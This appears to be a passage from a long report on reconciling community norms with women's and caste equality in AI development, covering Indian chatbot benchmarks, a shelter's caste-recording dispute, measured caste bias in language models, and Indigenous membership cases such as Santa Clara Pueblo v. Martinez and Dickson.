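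India ratified the convention in 1993 but declared that it would apply article 5(a) and the main article on marriage in line with its policy of "non-interference in the personal affairs of any Community without its initiative and consent". This leaves a developer in India with conflicting guidance, because international law requires the state to change sexist customs, while the state says it will wait for each community to ask. The declaration does not specify who can ask on a community's behalf. If only recognised leaders can, a change that all 14 women in Lucknow wanted would still not count as the community's initiative. The committee that monitors the convention has repeatedly urged India to reconsider the declaration.

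### Whether women's own preferences settle the matter

Suppose a developer asks the women, avoids the mistakes made in Kannauj, and finds that most of them prefer an unequal arrangement. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that this would not settle the question, because people who have few options often lower their expectations to match. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*.

Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A health service that relied on these answers alone would have given priority to the men. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village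 had no reliable clean water. They showed little anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities. Nussbaum concludes that a just society should guarantee everyone a set of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people ask for them.

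Critics reply that this allows outsiders to overrule women. Anyone who dislikes a woman's answer can call it adaptive, and then treat her protest as further evidence of adaptation. Uma Narayan's essay *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses the veiled Pirzada women of a Sufi community in Delhi. They complained that veiling was uncomfortable and restricted their movement, but also valued it as a sign of propriety and of their community's standing. Narayan sees them as bargaining within limits they understand well. An outsider who discounts their preference may take away their best available option without removing those limits.

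Both sides have a point, and they conflict less than they seem to. Sen's widows were reporting on their health, which a doctor could check, while the Pirzada women were weighing advantages and disadvantages that an outsider can't easily measure. Serene Khader, in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), suggests treating a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk to the woman about what she would want under better conditions. This seems right, because suspicion justifies further questions. It should apply equally to answers the questioner likes. The equal scenes in Lucknow may also have been an adaptation to a room run by a women's charity.

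### Later evaluations in India

Two organisations behind the 2024 study, Microsoft Research and the data company Karya, later worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to build *Samiksha*, a test of how well chatbots answer questions in Indian languages. Native speakers write the questions in their own languages and about their own concerns, which avoids the main faults of the Kannauj task.

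Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe the health pilot in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They interviewed five civil society organisations, then paid 15 people, 11 of them women, to write questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One woman who had given birth by Caesarean said that everybody was telling her to have another child, and asked whether a normal delivery would be safe. Another question was whether wearing jeans at night makes women infertile. The researchers found tension between personal choice and family authority throughout the questions.

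The pilot reports no open clash between what a community prefers and women's equality. The closest case is one organisation's advice on how a chatbot should answer a woman whose family is resisting her plan to take up new training. The organisation said the chatbot should acknowledge the family context, not just invoke her individual freedom and tell her to avoid them. This is sensible advice about tone, since a woman who lives with her family can't easily avoid them. But it leaves open whether the chatbot should help her get the training. A chatbot that helped her persuade her father would be following the advice, but so might one that told her to wait until he agreed.

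The full version, described in *Samiksha* by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, contains 23,785 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. The legal questions cover marriage and inheritance, where conflicts over equality are likely. Native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 3 on content, language, trustworthiness and understanding of the local context, and the overall score is the average of the four. None of these criteria measures whether the answer treats women as equals. Advice that a widow should leave her share of the land to her brothers-in-law could therefore score well if it was clear, fluent and familiar. Civil society experts also helped develop the rubrics, but the overall score can't reveal a conflict between local norms and women's equality.

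An example from the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* shows how an AI model can attend to context without giving up on safety or equality. A woman writes, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. The organisation prefers two other answers, both in her mix of languages. The first gives the number of a confidential women's helpline. The second explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is different from sending him to jail. This is true, but he can go to prison if he breaches the order, and she would need to know that.

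Some people would call her reluctance an adaptive preference, but the suggested answers don't depend on whether it is one. They fit what she wants and include options she may not have known she had, which is roughly what Khader recommends. But her wish for safety is already consistent with her rights, and it would be harder to answer a mother-in-law who asked how to make her daughter-in-law more obedient.

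*Samiksha* leaves equality out of its main score, while other projects measure it using a standard that researchers chose. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) used a purpose-built list of words to score South Asian biases in model outputs. In Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi, to-do lists for women scored 0.307 for bias and those for men scored 0.043. Someone applying article 5(a) would look for such a gap, but the score doesn't show which of the lists women in the region would object to.

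Urvashi Aneja, Aarushi Gupta and colleagues came closer to combining the two approaches. Digital Futures Lab's *From Code to Consequence* describes their project, which ran from August 2023 to July 2024 and included user research with disadvantaged women who had little or no experience of chatbots. Digital Futures Lab's *Key Recommendations for Fostering Gender Equity in Indian LLMs* takes equality as its goal, and the published summaries record no case in which the women preferred something that conflicted with that goal. This is poor evidence that no such cases exist, because the researchers wanted to learn what the women needed from chatbots. At a panel in June 2026, Gupta still described standardising criteria for gender bias in Indian languages as difficult, according to gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *gLOCAL'26 event proceedings* (2026).

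Evaluators in *Samiksha* already compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, so researchers could use the same procedure to test directly for a clash. They could present two equally fluent answers to the question about training, one that helps the woman enrol and one that advises her to respect her family's decision. They would need to report the choices of young women, older women and men separately, and to ask the evaluators again after a discussion.

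## A women's shelter that wanted to record caste

The researchers in Lucknow and Kannauj never had to refuse anything the women asked for, but Gandu and Gautam, who designed record-keeping software for a women's charity in southern India, refused a request and lost the charity as a partner. The charity's staff wanted to record the name of each client's caste, and *Conflict in Community-Based Design* (Gandu and Gautam, 2025) explains why the two designers would not build the field. The software was a web application with no AI in it, but a developer who asks a community partner what a model should record, mention or avoid could face the same disagreement.

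### Caste and the official categories

Caste ranks people by the group they are born into. There are several thousand of these groups. Many have a traditional occupation, and most people still marry within their own group. Brahmins, traditionally priests, rank highest and Dalits lowest. Other castes long treated Dalits as "untouchable", left them work such as cleaning latrines, and kept them away from wells and temples. Caste is rooted in Hindu scripture and ritual, but some Muslims, Christians, Sikhs and Buddhists in South Asia practise it too. People often act on caste without mentioning it, for example when an employer guesses an applicant's caste from a surname, or a household keeps a separate cup for the cleaner.

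Indian governments sort disadvantaged groups into official categories. The Scheduled Castes are mostly Dalits, the Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities, and the Other Backward Classes are mostly castes in the middle of the hierarchy. The Government of India's *Combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports submitted by India* (2023), sent to a UN committee, puts the Scheduled Castes at 201.4 million in the 2011 census, or 16.6 per cent of the population. All three groups have *reservations*, which are fixed shares of government jobs and college places, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes also have reserved seats in parliament. Claiming a reserved job or college place usually requires a caste certificate.

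### How the project ended

The charity, which Gandu and Gautam call Seva, opened in 2014 and has sheltered more than 3,000 women after domestic violence or a mental health crisis. The designers worked from the United States and never visited because of visa problems and a lack of money. For two years they did everything by video call and WhatsApp. They interviewed ten staff members, who described long hours, high turnover and case notes scattered across personal notebooks. When a former client came back, staff often struggled to find out what the charity had already done for her. To fix this, the designers built a web application modelled on the charity's paper forms and seven of its case files.

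The paper forms had fields for a client's national identity number, bank details and caste. The caste field was a blank line where staff wrote the client's particular caste, not just her official category. When the designers asked why the charity needed identity numbers and bank details, staff said they used them to get clients government benefits. The designers and staff then agreed to make the sensitive fields optional. The designers did not ask about caste, and they left it out of the digital forms without telling anyone.

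They raised the omission only after they had demonstrated the application and staff had welcomed it. Kavitha, the charity's owner (all names are pseudonyms), replied, "caste is very important, please add it in the forms", because many entitlements depend on it. Anita, who managed the records, said it would help to show the charity's impact and to tell clients apart. If two clients were named Padma, staff would call one "Swakula Padma", where Swakula is a caste marker.

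As a compromise, the designers offered a set of buttons for Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe and Other Backward Class. Staff objected more forcefully than before. One said that India is a caste-based society "whether we like it or not", and that staff could not understand a client's background if they ignored caste. The designers replied that the buttons were enough for claiming benefits, and asked staff to try the new version in their daily work. Staff agreed but never used it, and did not answer the designers' follow-up messages. Much later, Anita wrote that the charity's priorities had changed. In May 2024 the designers emailed a summary of their findings, and had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

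Gandu and Gautam admit that they inferred the breakdown from the silence and the change in tone. Taken at face value, Anita's message describes no quarrel, and an overworked charity with high turnover has other reasons to drop new software, so the disagreement over caste may not have ended the project. The disagreement itself is better documented, because the designers wrote down what the staff said. The paper quotes the staff, but they had no part in writing it, and Gandu and Gautam acknowledge that the charity lacks an equal voice in it.

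### The blank line or the buttons

The staff argued that knowing a woman's caste would help them find her support. A woman who has left a violent husband may have no income, and her caste can decide whether she gets a fee waiver or a reserved job. The charity's legal adviser might also need to know her caste. The Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 provides special courts and financial relief, but only for victims who belong to one of those two categories and whose attackers belong to neither. A caseworker who did not know that a client was a Dalit could easily fail to mention the Act.

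The official categories are usually enough for this, as the designers said, but not always. Several southern states divide the Other Backward Classes into groups with separate quotas. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes similarly, and Telangana did so in 2025. A caseworker there has to know a client's caste, or at least her subgroup, to tell her which quota she can use.

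Religion creates another gap. The UN's Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (2007) noted reports that Dalits who convert to Islam or Christianity lose their reservations. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that such a conversion ends Scheduled Caste status at once, according to a committee member quoted in UN Geneva's summary of the committee's 2026 hearing on India. A convert's neighbours may still treat her as a Dalit, but the buttons would record her as Other Backward Class or under no category.

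The designers were worried because a case file lasts for years, and people who had no part in the original conversation may read it. The name of a particular caste can expose a woman to stigma more directly than a category that covers hundreds of castes. Gandu and Gautam also point out that people more commonly tell two Padmas apart by where they live. The Padma example is their best evidence, since it has nothing to do with benefits. It suggests that caste had become an everyday label for clients. Anita told Gandu and Gautam that "we are from upper caste", which may explain why the label seemed harmless to the staff.

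Gandu and Gautam have weaker evidence that caste affected the charity's care. They noticed that staff followed different procedures for clients whom "higher people" had referred, but staff explained that the phrase meant the media, other charities and the police. Nobody in the interviews named caste as a factor. Gandu and Gautam also object to a staff member's suggestion that women from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes suffer more domestic violence, which they consider a negative stereotype. But India's National Family Health Survey has also found higher rates among Scheduled Caste women. A government needs such figures to direct help, and the buttons would have supplied them.

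The designers had the better argument about the form. A category is enough for most benefits, and for the rest a caseworker can look at the client's certificate without typing her caste into a shared database. However, they handled the disagreement badly. They accepted benefits as a reason to collect bank details but not caste. They also built the software before discussing the caste field, so to the staff the missing field looked like a fault in a finished product. Gandu and Gautam don't regret refusing, but they think they should have said more clearly what they would not build and offered other help, such as with grant applications.

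### Clients whom nobody asked

Both sides said they were acting for the clients, but neither consulted them about the form. The designers had decided to work only with staff, which was defensible because a woman who depends on a shelter for her bed can hardly criticise its forms in front of the people who run it. As a result, the study has no evidence of what the women wanted.

The clients were an internal minority, and a developer seeking the community's view would naturally have asked the staff. By Anita's account, the staff came from higher castes than many of the women they served. They answered sincerely and knew a good deal about benefits, but their own castes would never be written on the form.

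The clients would probably have disagreed with one another too. One woman may want her caste on file because she plans to bring a case under the Atrocities Act. Another may be hiding from relatives who object to her marriage, and a caste name in a leaked file could help them find her. A field that each client could fill in, leave blank or delete would suit both, as long as nobody pressed them to complete it. That was a risk at Seva, where managers had asked for a button to mark forms as incomplete so that they could push counsellors to fill in every field. The designers could have tested the idea with former clients or with an organisation of Dalit women, who would have had less to fear from the shelter than current clients.

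### Caste in Indian and international law

Indian law forbids caste discrimination and also requires officials to know people's caste so that they can remedy it. Article 15 of the constitution, which appears in UN Women's *Constitution of India 1949, as amended to 2023*, bars the state from discriminating against citizens on grounds of caste, religion, sex, race or place of birth. It also bars anyone from using those grounds to keep a citizen out of shops, restaurants and hotels, or away from public wells and roads. A later clause allows special measures for disadvantaged castes, which gives reservations a constitutional basis.

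Article 17 of India's constitution abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice in any form. Parliament enforced it through the Protection of Civil Rights Act of 1955 and added the Atrocities Act in 1989. A village therefore cannot use custom as a legal defence for keeping Dalits away from its well. India's constitution banned untouchability without requiring the dominant castes to agree, whereas under its CEDAW declaration India waits for a community's initiative before changing sexist customs.

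International law is less settled. The convention against racial discrimination, which India ratified in 1968, covers race, colour, descent, and national or ethnic origin, but does not mention caste. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General Recommendation XXIX on Article 1, Paragraph 1, of the Convention (Descent)* (2002) interprets "descent" to include caste and similar systems of inherited status. India's government replies that its own delegates proposed the word in 1965 to clear up confusion about "national origin", that no delegate suggested it would cover caste, and that India's constitution lists caste and descent separately. UN Geneva reports that the Indian delegation called the recommendation unacceptable at the hearing in August 2026. A week later, the committee's *Concluding observations on the combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports of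 India* (2026) reaffirmed it.

India's account of the drafting is a serious argument, and the committee's recommendations do not bind states. But lawyers interpret a treaty mainly by its ordinary wording and purpose, and people inherit caste by descent. A developer does not have to settle the question, because Indian law already forbids caste discrimination. India objects to the committee's supervision and to new treaty obligations.

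The committee's advice is also useful because it depends on why someone wants to know a person's caste. In its 2002 recommendation, the committee asked states for separate data on communities that suffer discrimination by descent, and on the women in them, and asked states to act against employers who investigate the descent of job applicants. In 2026 it urged India to let people identify themselves in the census and to protect their anonymity. It also recommended a protocol for violence against Dalit women that takes caste into account from "the point of first contact" and includes temporary shelter. By this standard, Seva had good reason to find out whether a client was a Dalit, but none to use her caste as a nickname.

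In parts of northern India, the leading men of a caste or lineage enforce its norms through assemblies called *khap panchayats*, which punish couples who marry against the assembly's wishes. The punishments range from social boycott to death. The assemblies are an example of strong legal pluralism because they operate without the state's permission, and the couples are the internal minority. In *Shakti Vahini v. Union of India* (2018), the Supreme Court of India ruled that no assembly may stop two consenting adults from marrying. The court ordered police to tell organisers that a planned assembly was illegal and, if it met anyway, to attend and film it. If an assembly ordered action against a couple, police had to open a criminal case and protect the couple. Officers who ignored these orders would face disciplinary action.

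An officer cannot follow the court's orders without paying attention to caste, because they tell police in the affected areas to be especially alert when they hear of a marriage between castes or religions. Poor records had made the killings hard to count. Delhi's police kept no separate figures, and Uttar Pradesh told the court it had no reported cases from 2010 to 2012. But the petitioner, which had studied honour killings in the west of the state, described a growing number. In 2026 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination was still hearing of killings over caste "honour" and urged India to make them a specific crime.

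### Caste bias in language models

Language models learn about caste from the text they train on, so removing a caste field does not make a system neutral. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) measured this in 11 models. It builds on BBQ, an older test in which a model reads a short story about two people from different groups and answers a question about them. Some of the stories leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is that it is impossible to tell. BBQ's usual score for these ambiguous stories works out as:

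bias = (answers that fit the stereotype − answers that contradict it) ÷ all answers

A score of 0 means the model leans neither way, and 1 means it chooses the stereotype every time. *ImplicitBBQ* compares stories that name a person's group with stories that only hint at it through characteristics people associate with the group.

The open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 0.60 when the ambiguous stories only hinted at caste, higher than for any other characteristic in the test. Their scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some models also scored fairly high when the story named the caste, including Llama-3.1-8B at 0.48. Two commercial models did better on the hints, with Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.23 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at 0.15. When the story contained the answer, scores on the hints fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so the models mainly used stereotypes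 when the story left the answer out.

Both commercial models are small, cheap ones, and their makers have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures will date quickly. The difference between naming caste and hinting at it matters more, because it suggests that training has done more to reduce stereotyping in response to caste names than to the indirect signs people usually use to guess caste. If a charity asked a model to summarise its case notes, a client's job and neighbourhood could trigger the same stereotypes even if the form had no caste field.

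Broader tests found similar bias. *FairI Tales* (2025) covered 85 Indian identity groups and found strong bias against marginalised ones in 14 models. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 7,200 stories about Indian weddings and other life events, and compared the characters with census figures. Dominant castes and religions were heavily overrepresented, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 favoured Brahmins and Banias, a trading caste, and underrepresented two Dalit castes, the Valmikis and Chamars.

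Ordinary users can encounter the same behaviour. In October 2025 the journalist Nilesh Christopher reported in *MIT Technology Review* on Dhiraj Singha, a sociologist from a Dalit neighbourhood in West Bengal who asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application. The chatbot gave his surname as Sharma, which Indians associate with privileged castes. Christopher also found that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped ending for 80 of 105 test sentences about caste.

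The researchers' choices also affect these results. *AMBEDKAR* lists "Kshatriyas" as a harmful completion of a sentence about which group formed India's nobility. Kshatriyas are the traditional warrior class, so a history teacher might give the same answer. *IndiCASA* (2025) scored open-ended text by its similarity to known stereotypes and found disability bias especially persistent, so caste may not be the worst problem on every measure.

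### Why a model should not ignore caste

A filter that blocks caste names would block complaints of caste abuse along with the insults. A developer who reads these results may want one anyway, because many people use caste names as insults and a filter is the simplest way to make the model avoid caste altogether. But the Atrocities Act makes it a crime to abuse a Dalit by caste name in public view, and a woman who wants to report this has to repeat the word.

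Telling the model to treat everyone alike is less crude, but it can fail the same woman. Suppose she tells a chatbot that her husband's family, who belong to a dominant caste, beat her and won't let her touch the cooking pots. A chatbot that ignored caste would give her a helpline number and explain the domestic violence law. That would be good advice for any woman in India, but it would leave out the Atrocities Act, which provides special courts and relief payments. Parliament passed the Act because the general law had not protected Dalits well enough.

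Ignoring caste would also hide the model's faults from its developer. Tests such as *ImplicitBBQ* have to label people by caste to compare how a model treats them. A company that removed caste from its tests would struggle to discover that its model changes Dalit applicants' surnames to Sharma. *AMBEDKAR* proposes a method that evens out a model's bias scores across castes. That might improve the model's stories, but equal scores aren't enough for a Dalit woman asking for legal advice, who needs an answer that fits her case, which may not be the answer her neighbour needs.

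A better rule would depend on purpose, as the UN committee's advice does. The model could discuss caste when a user raises it and explain any law that applies. It would not guess a person's caste from a name, or let caste affect how it ranks tenants or job applicants. Some women will be too ashamed or frightened to mention caste, though, and a model that never guesses may not tell them about the Atrocities Act. It could reduce this risk by briefly mentioning the Act to anyone in India who reports violence.

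Purpose is also hard to judge from a question. A history student and a father suspicious of his daughter's boyfriend can both ask which castes use a certain surname. A model can explain the surname's history and refuse to work out a named person's caste, but the history may be all the father needs.

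## Indigenous membership rules and women's equality

Indigenous nations in the United States and Canada govern their members, unlike the shelter staff in southern India, who could decide what went on a form but did not govern the women they helped. The nations have constitutions, elections and sometimes courts, and they had their own law before either country existed. An outsider therefore has more reason to defer to them than to a charity or a focus group. But a member also has more to lose under their rules, because the nation can decide whether she may live on its land and whether her children are members.

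### A tribe that excluded some women's children

In 1939 the council of Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in northern New Mexico with about 1,200 members living on its reservation, passed an ordinance that granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation and took part in its life, but they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. After her death, they would have no right to stay on the reservation or inherit her home.

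Martinez failed to persuade the tribe to change the ordinance, so she and her daughter Audrey sued. The US constitution's limits on government do not bind tribes, but the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 required them to give everyone under their jurisdiction equal protection of tribal law. The trial judge upheld the ordinance, finding that it reflected patriarchal values that still mattered in the Pueblo, and that the Pueblo's people should choose which traditions to keep because they "must live with the decision every day". The appeals court disagreed because it considered the ordinance too recent, and too poor a guide to who was culturally a Santa Claran, to justify treating the sexes differently.

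In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear the case, and reversed the appeals court without deciding whether the ordinance was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that nobody can sue a tribe unless Congress clearly allows it, and Congress had not. The Pueblo's governor had no such immunity, so Marshall also considered whether the Act implied a right to sue tribal officials. He concluded that it did not, because the only remedy it provides is habeas corpus, which lets a detained person ask a court whether the detention is lawful, and because Congress had considered broader federal review but dropped it after several tribes objected.

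Marshall concluded that Congress had left out other remedies on purpose. Congress wanted to strengthen both members' rights and tribal self-government, and lawsuits in federal court would help protect those rights but weaken self-government. They would also be expensive for poor tribes and would require federal judges to rule on customs they knew little about. Martinez could take her claim to the tribe's own forums, and Congress could open the federal courts later if those forums failed.

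Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, pointed out that the Pueblo's council held both legislative and judicial power, so the body that had passed the ordinance would also judge it. He thought Congress had already made the main intrusion on self-government by giving members rights against their tribes, and that those rights might mean nothing if members could not enforce them.

This objection is hard to answer, and it applies to tribes beyond Santa Clara. In 1976, only 117 of the 287 tribal governments in the United States had working courts. Marshall may still have read the Act correctly, in which case the fault lay with Congress. A chatbot would be wrong to tell a user that the Supreme Court had found such rules fair to women, though the ruling is easy to mistake for approval of the ordinance.

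### A Canadian statute that took away a woman's status

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick, lost her legal status as an "Indian" when she married a non-Indian man in 1970. Canada's Indian Act took status from every Indian woman who married a non-Indian man, but Indian men who married non-Indian women kept theirs. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), about 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men between 1965 and 1978, a third of all marriages by Indian women.

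When her marriage ended, Lovelace took her children back to Tobique, where she no longer had a right to live. The band council would not give her a new house because it gave priority to registered Indians. According to her submission, she could stay only because some band members threatened violence against anyone who tried to remove her.

Canada admitted that the rule needed reform but defended its origins. The government argued that reserve land had to go to a defined group and that Indian families had traditionally traced legal claims through the father. It also said that farming communities in the nineteenth century had seen non-Indian men as a greater threat to reserve land than non-Indian women. It added that it could change the law only in consultation with Indians, who were divided over equal rights. Lovelace denied that Indian families had traditionally traced legal claims through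 the father.

Whatever the older custom was, the rule came from Canada's parliament, which first passed a version of it in 1869. This is an extreme case of outside law entering a semi-autonomous social field. After a century under the statute, some members could well have regarded the rule as their own tradition, and a researcher who asked them about community norms would have recorded it as one.

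The obvious complaint was sex discrimination, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had bound Canada only since August 1976, six years after the wedding. The committee therefore could not judge Lovelace's original loss of status, only effects that continued after that date. Most of the effects she listed, such as losing access to certain loans and to free timber, did not involve Covenant rights. The last one she listed was the loss of her home community, its culture and her identity.

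Article 27 of the Covenant covers that loss. It protects the right of members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture "in community with the other members of their group". The committee first decided that Lovelace belonged to the minority, whatever the Indian Act said about her status, because she had grown up on the reserve and kept her ties to it. Keeping her out interfered with her access to her culture and language because no Maliseet community like hers existed anywhere else, although Article 27 does not guarantee anyone a home on a reserve.

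A state can justify such interference, since it may need to limit who lives on a reserve to protect the land and the group's identity. The committee required a reasonable and objective justification that was consistent with the rest of the Covenant, including its ban on discrimination. It did not think that preserving the tribe's identity required excluding a divorced woman who had been born into the tribe, and found that Canada had violated article 27.

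The committee then declined to rule on the equality articles. One member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that Canada had breached those too, because the Act was still in force and still disadvantaged Lovelace as a woman. Bouziri's approach would have helped more people, because the committee relied heavily on Lovelace's divorce, and a woman still married to an outsider could not be sure that the ruling covered her.

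Article 27 did have one advantage in that it fitted Lovelace's request to return to Maliseet life. The committee could support her without finding anything wrong with Maliseet culture.

Canada's parliament repealed the rule in 1985 and let women who had lost their status regain it, but some still had trouble rejoining their communities. In *The Dissent in Dickson v Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation*, Koshan, Hamilton and Watson Hamilton mention decades of litigation over Indigenous women's claims against the Sawridge First Nation in Alberta.

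### A self-governing nation under the Canadian Charter

The Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation in the Yukon has about 560 members, according to Indigenous Watchdog's *Government Commitments*, and fewer than half live in Old Crow, its main village. Its constitution, which it adopted under a 1993 agreement with the Canadian and Yukon governments, requires the chief and councillors to live on the nation's land. In a statement that Indigenous Watchdog reposted, the nation says its General Assembly chose this rule by consensus, guided by Elders. A later revision gave winning candidates 14 days to move there.

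Cindy Dickson wanted to run for the council but lived in Whitehorse, 800 kilometres to the south. The Court of Appeal of Yukon's *Dickson v Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2021) records that she had a job there and that her son needed to be near a full-service hospital. She argued that the residency rule violated the equality guarantee in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution since 1982.

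The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against her in *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024). The judges first considered whether the Charter bound the nation, and six of the seven held that it did, mainly because the nation is a government by nature. Justice Malcolm Rowe would have held that the Charter did not apply to the residency rule.

Applying the Charter did not settle the case, because section 25 forbids courts to interpret Charter rights in a way that takes away from the rights of Aboriginal peoples. Watson Hamilton, Hamilton and Koshan (2025), in *Charter Sections 15 and 25*, set out the majority's test, which has four steps:

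1. The person suing shows that, on its face, the rule breaches a Charter right.
2. The nation shows that the rule exercises a collective right protecting "Indigenous difference". This covers interests connected to cultural difference, prior occupancy of the land, prior sovereignty, or treaty-making.
3. The nation shows that the two rights are in irreconcilable conflict. If they are, the collective right prevails.
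4. The court checks for other limits on the collective right, such as the constitution's guarantees of equality between men and women.

Dickson succeeded at the first step and lost at the next two. The majority accepted that living in Old Crow keeps leaders connected to the land and helps the nation resist outside forces that draw its citizens away. Dickson had proposed reserving one of the four council seats for a member living in Whitehorse, but the majority said this would undermine, more than incidentally, the nation's right to decide who governs it.

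Justices Sheilah Martin and Michelle O'Bonsawin, the court's only Indigenous judge, would have struck the rule down. They thought section 25 was meant mainly for challenges by outsiders, such as non-Indigenous fishers objecting to an Indigenous fishing programme. When a nation's own members challenge a rule, they argued, the nation should generally have to justify it under section 1 of the Charter, which contains Canada's version of the limitation test. They accepted that the residency rule had an important aim and helped to achieve it. But they found that the nation had not shown that it had looked for a milder alternative, and suggested that Dickson's reserved seat might have been one.

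Martin and O'Bonsawin were also worried about creating "Charter-free zones", particularly for women. The old marrying-out rule had driven many women and children away from their communities, and a residency rule could exclude them again. They also wanted section 25 to cover only rights unique to Indigenous peoples. Koshan and colleagues object that hardly any rule would qualify and that the dissenters never considered the nation's own reasons for its residency rule.

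That criticism is fair, but the dissenters were right to ask about milder alternatives. The majority asked whether a compromise would diminish the nation's control over its council, and almost any compromise would. Three Federal Court rulings in 2025 show how strongly this test favours the nation. All three upheld residency rules for candidates in First Nations that still operate under the Indian Act. In one, the candidate lived only 12 kilometres from the reserve and had strong ties to the community. The judge said the nation could have drawn the line elsewhere, but that it was not the court's role to redraw it.

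The majority did say that a collective right protected by section 25 "does not shelter gender-based discrimination". An ordinance like Santa Clara's, which openly treats mothers and fathers differently, would very likely fail at the fourth step. Indirect discrimination is harder to prove. In one of the 2025 cases, Gina Donald-Potskin, a member of the Sawridge First Nation, argued that the Nation's residency rule for chiefs burdened women because so many had lost their status through marriage. The judge agreed that section 25 could not protect sex discrimination, but found too little evidence connecting the rule to sex.

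Koshan and colleagues report that Dickson won a seat on the Vuntut Gwitchin council in 2025, presumably after meeting the residency requirement.

### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka drew a line similar to the dissenters' in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices about their lives, and that a small nation can lose its culture when a larger society outvotes it or buys its land. *External protections*, such as reserved land, guard against this. *Internal restrictions* limit the basic liberties of the group's own members in the name of tradition or solidarity. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* quotes Kymlicka's view that external protections are "clearly justified" by liberal ideas of equality. Kymlicka thinks liberals should oppose internal restrictions, but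 doubts that a state usually has the right to force a self-governing nation to drop them. Except in extreme cases such as slavery, Kymlicka prefers persuasion and international review.

Membership rules don't fit this distinction well. Santa Clara's ordinance limited outsiders' claims on the Pueblo's land at the expense of women in the tribe. Canada defended the marrying-out rule as protection for reserve land. The Vuntut Gwitchin residency rule both defends against outside pressure and limits members who live elsewhere. Membership rules also determine who counts as an insider. Audrey Martinez was legally an outsider only because of the ordinance she was challenging. The *Dickson* majority refused to create separate tests for internal and external claims partly because courts can't always tell them apart.

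It is more useful to ask whether the group could get the same protection without burdening only one sex. Santa Clara could have excluded the children of everyone who married out, or admitted all of those who grew up on the reservation. Either rule would have limited the number of members, so protecting the land didn't require treating mothers differently from fathers. These alternatives don't settle who should make the Pueblo change its ordinance. On that point, Kymlicka's caution is compatible with the outcome in *Martinez*, since one can think the ordinance unjust and still doubt that a federal court should strike it down.

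The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought defenders of group rights, including Kymlicka, paid too little attention to what happens inside groups. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she described a real tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultures. She argued that many cultures are most concerned with marriage, sex and family life, where rules weigh most heavily on women, and that those who speak for a group are often its older men. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she added that group rights often strengthen an existing hierarchy, whereas women's rights do not let powerful women control weaker ones. She wanted women, especially young women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

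*Martinez* fits this argument closely, because a council that made a rule about women's marriages could also judge the women's complaints. *Lovelace* fits it less well, because Canada's parliament wrote the rule and a right to minority culture helped Lovelace. Still, the band council relied on the rule when it allocated houses, and Canada used disagreement among Indians as a reason to delay reform. Okin's description of the leaders doesn't match the Vuntut Gwitchin, whose chief, Pauline Frost, is a woman who previously worked as the nation's negotiator.

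In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha makes a broader objection, accusing Okin of portraying minority cultures as monolithic. Events on the Tobique Reserve support his objection, since some band members were ready to fight to keep Lovelace there. But their support for her also helps Okin's argument, because it means an outsider can side with a woman without siding against her whole community.

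Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, agrees that culture can confine people but is puzzled that critics so often treat women's issues as the only problem. *Dickson* is a good example. The rule burdened a parent who needed to live near a hospital, and would have burdened a father in the same way. The limits the majority named concern equality between men and women, so a gay or disabled member can't be sure of the same protection.

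The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would tolerate even illiberal communities. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) agrees with Okin that the conflict is real but gives priority to toleration. According to Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, Kukathas requires that dissenting members be free to leave. That freedom would not have helped Martinez, Lovelace and Dickson, who wanted to belong or to take a fuller part. An opt-out from community law would not have helped them either, because general law cannot make someone a full member of a nation that excludes her.

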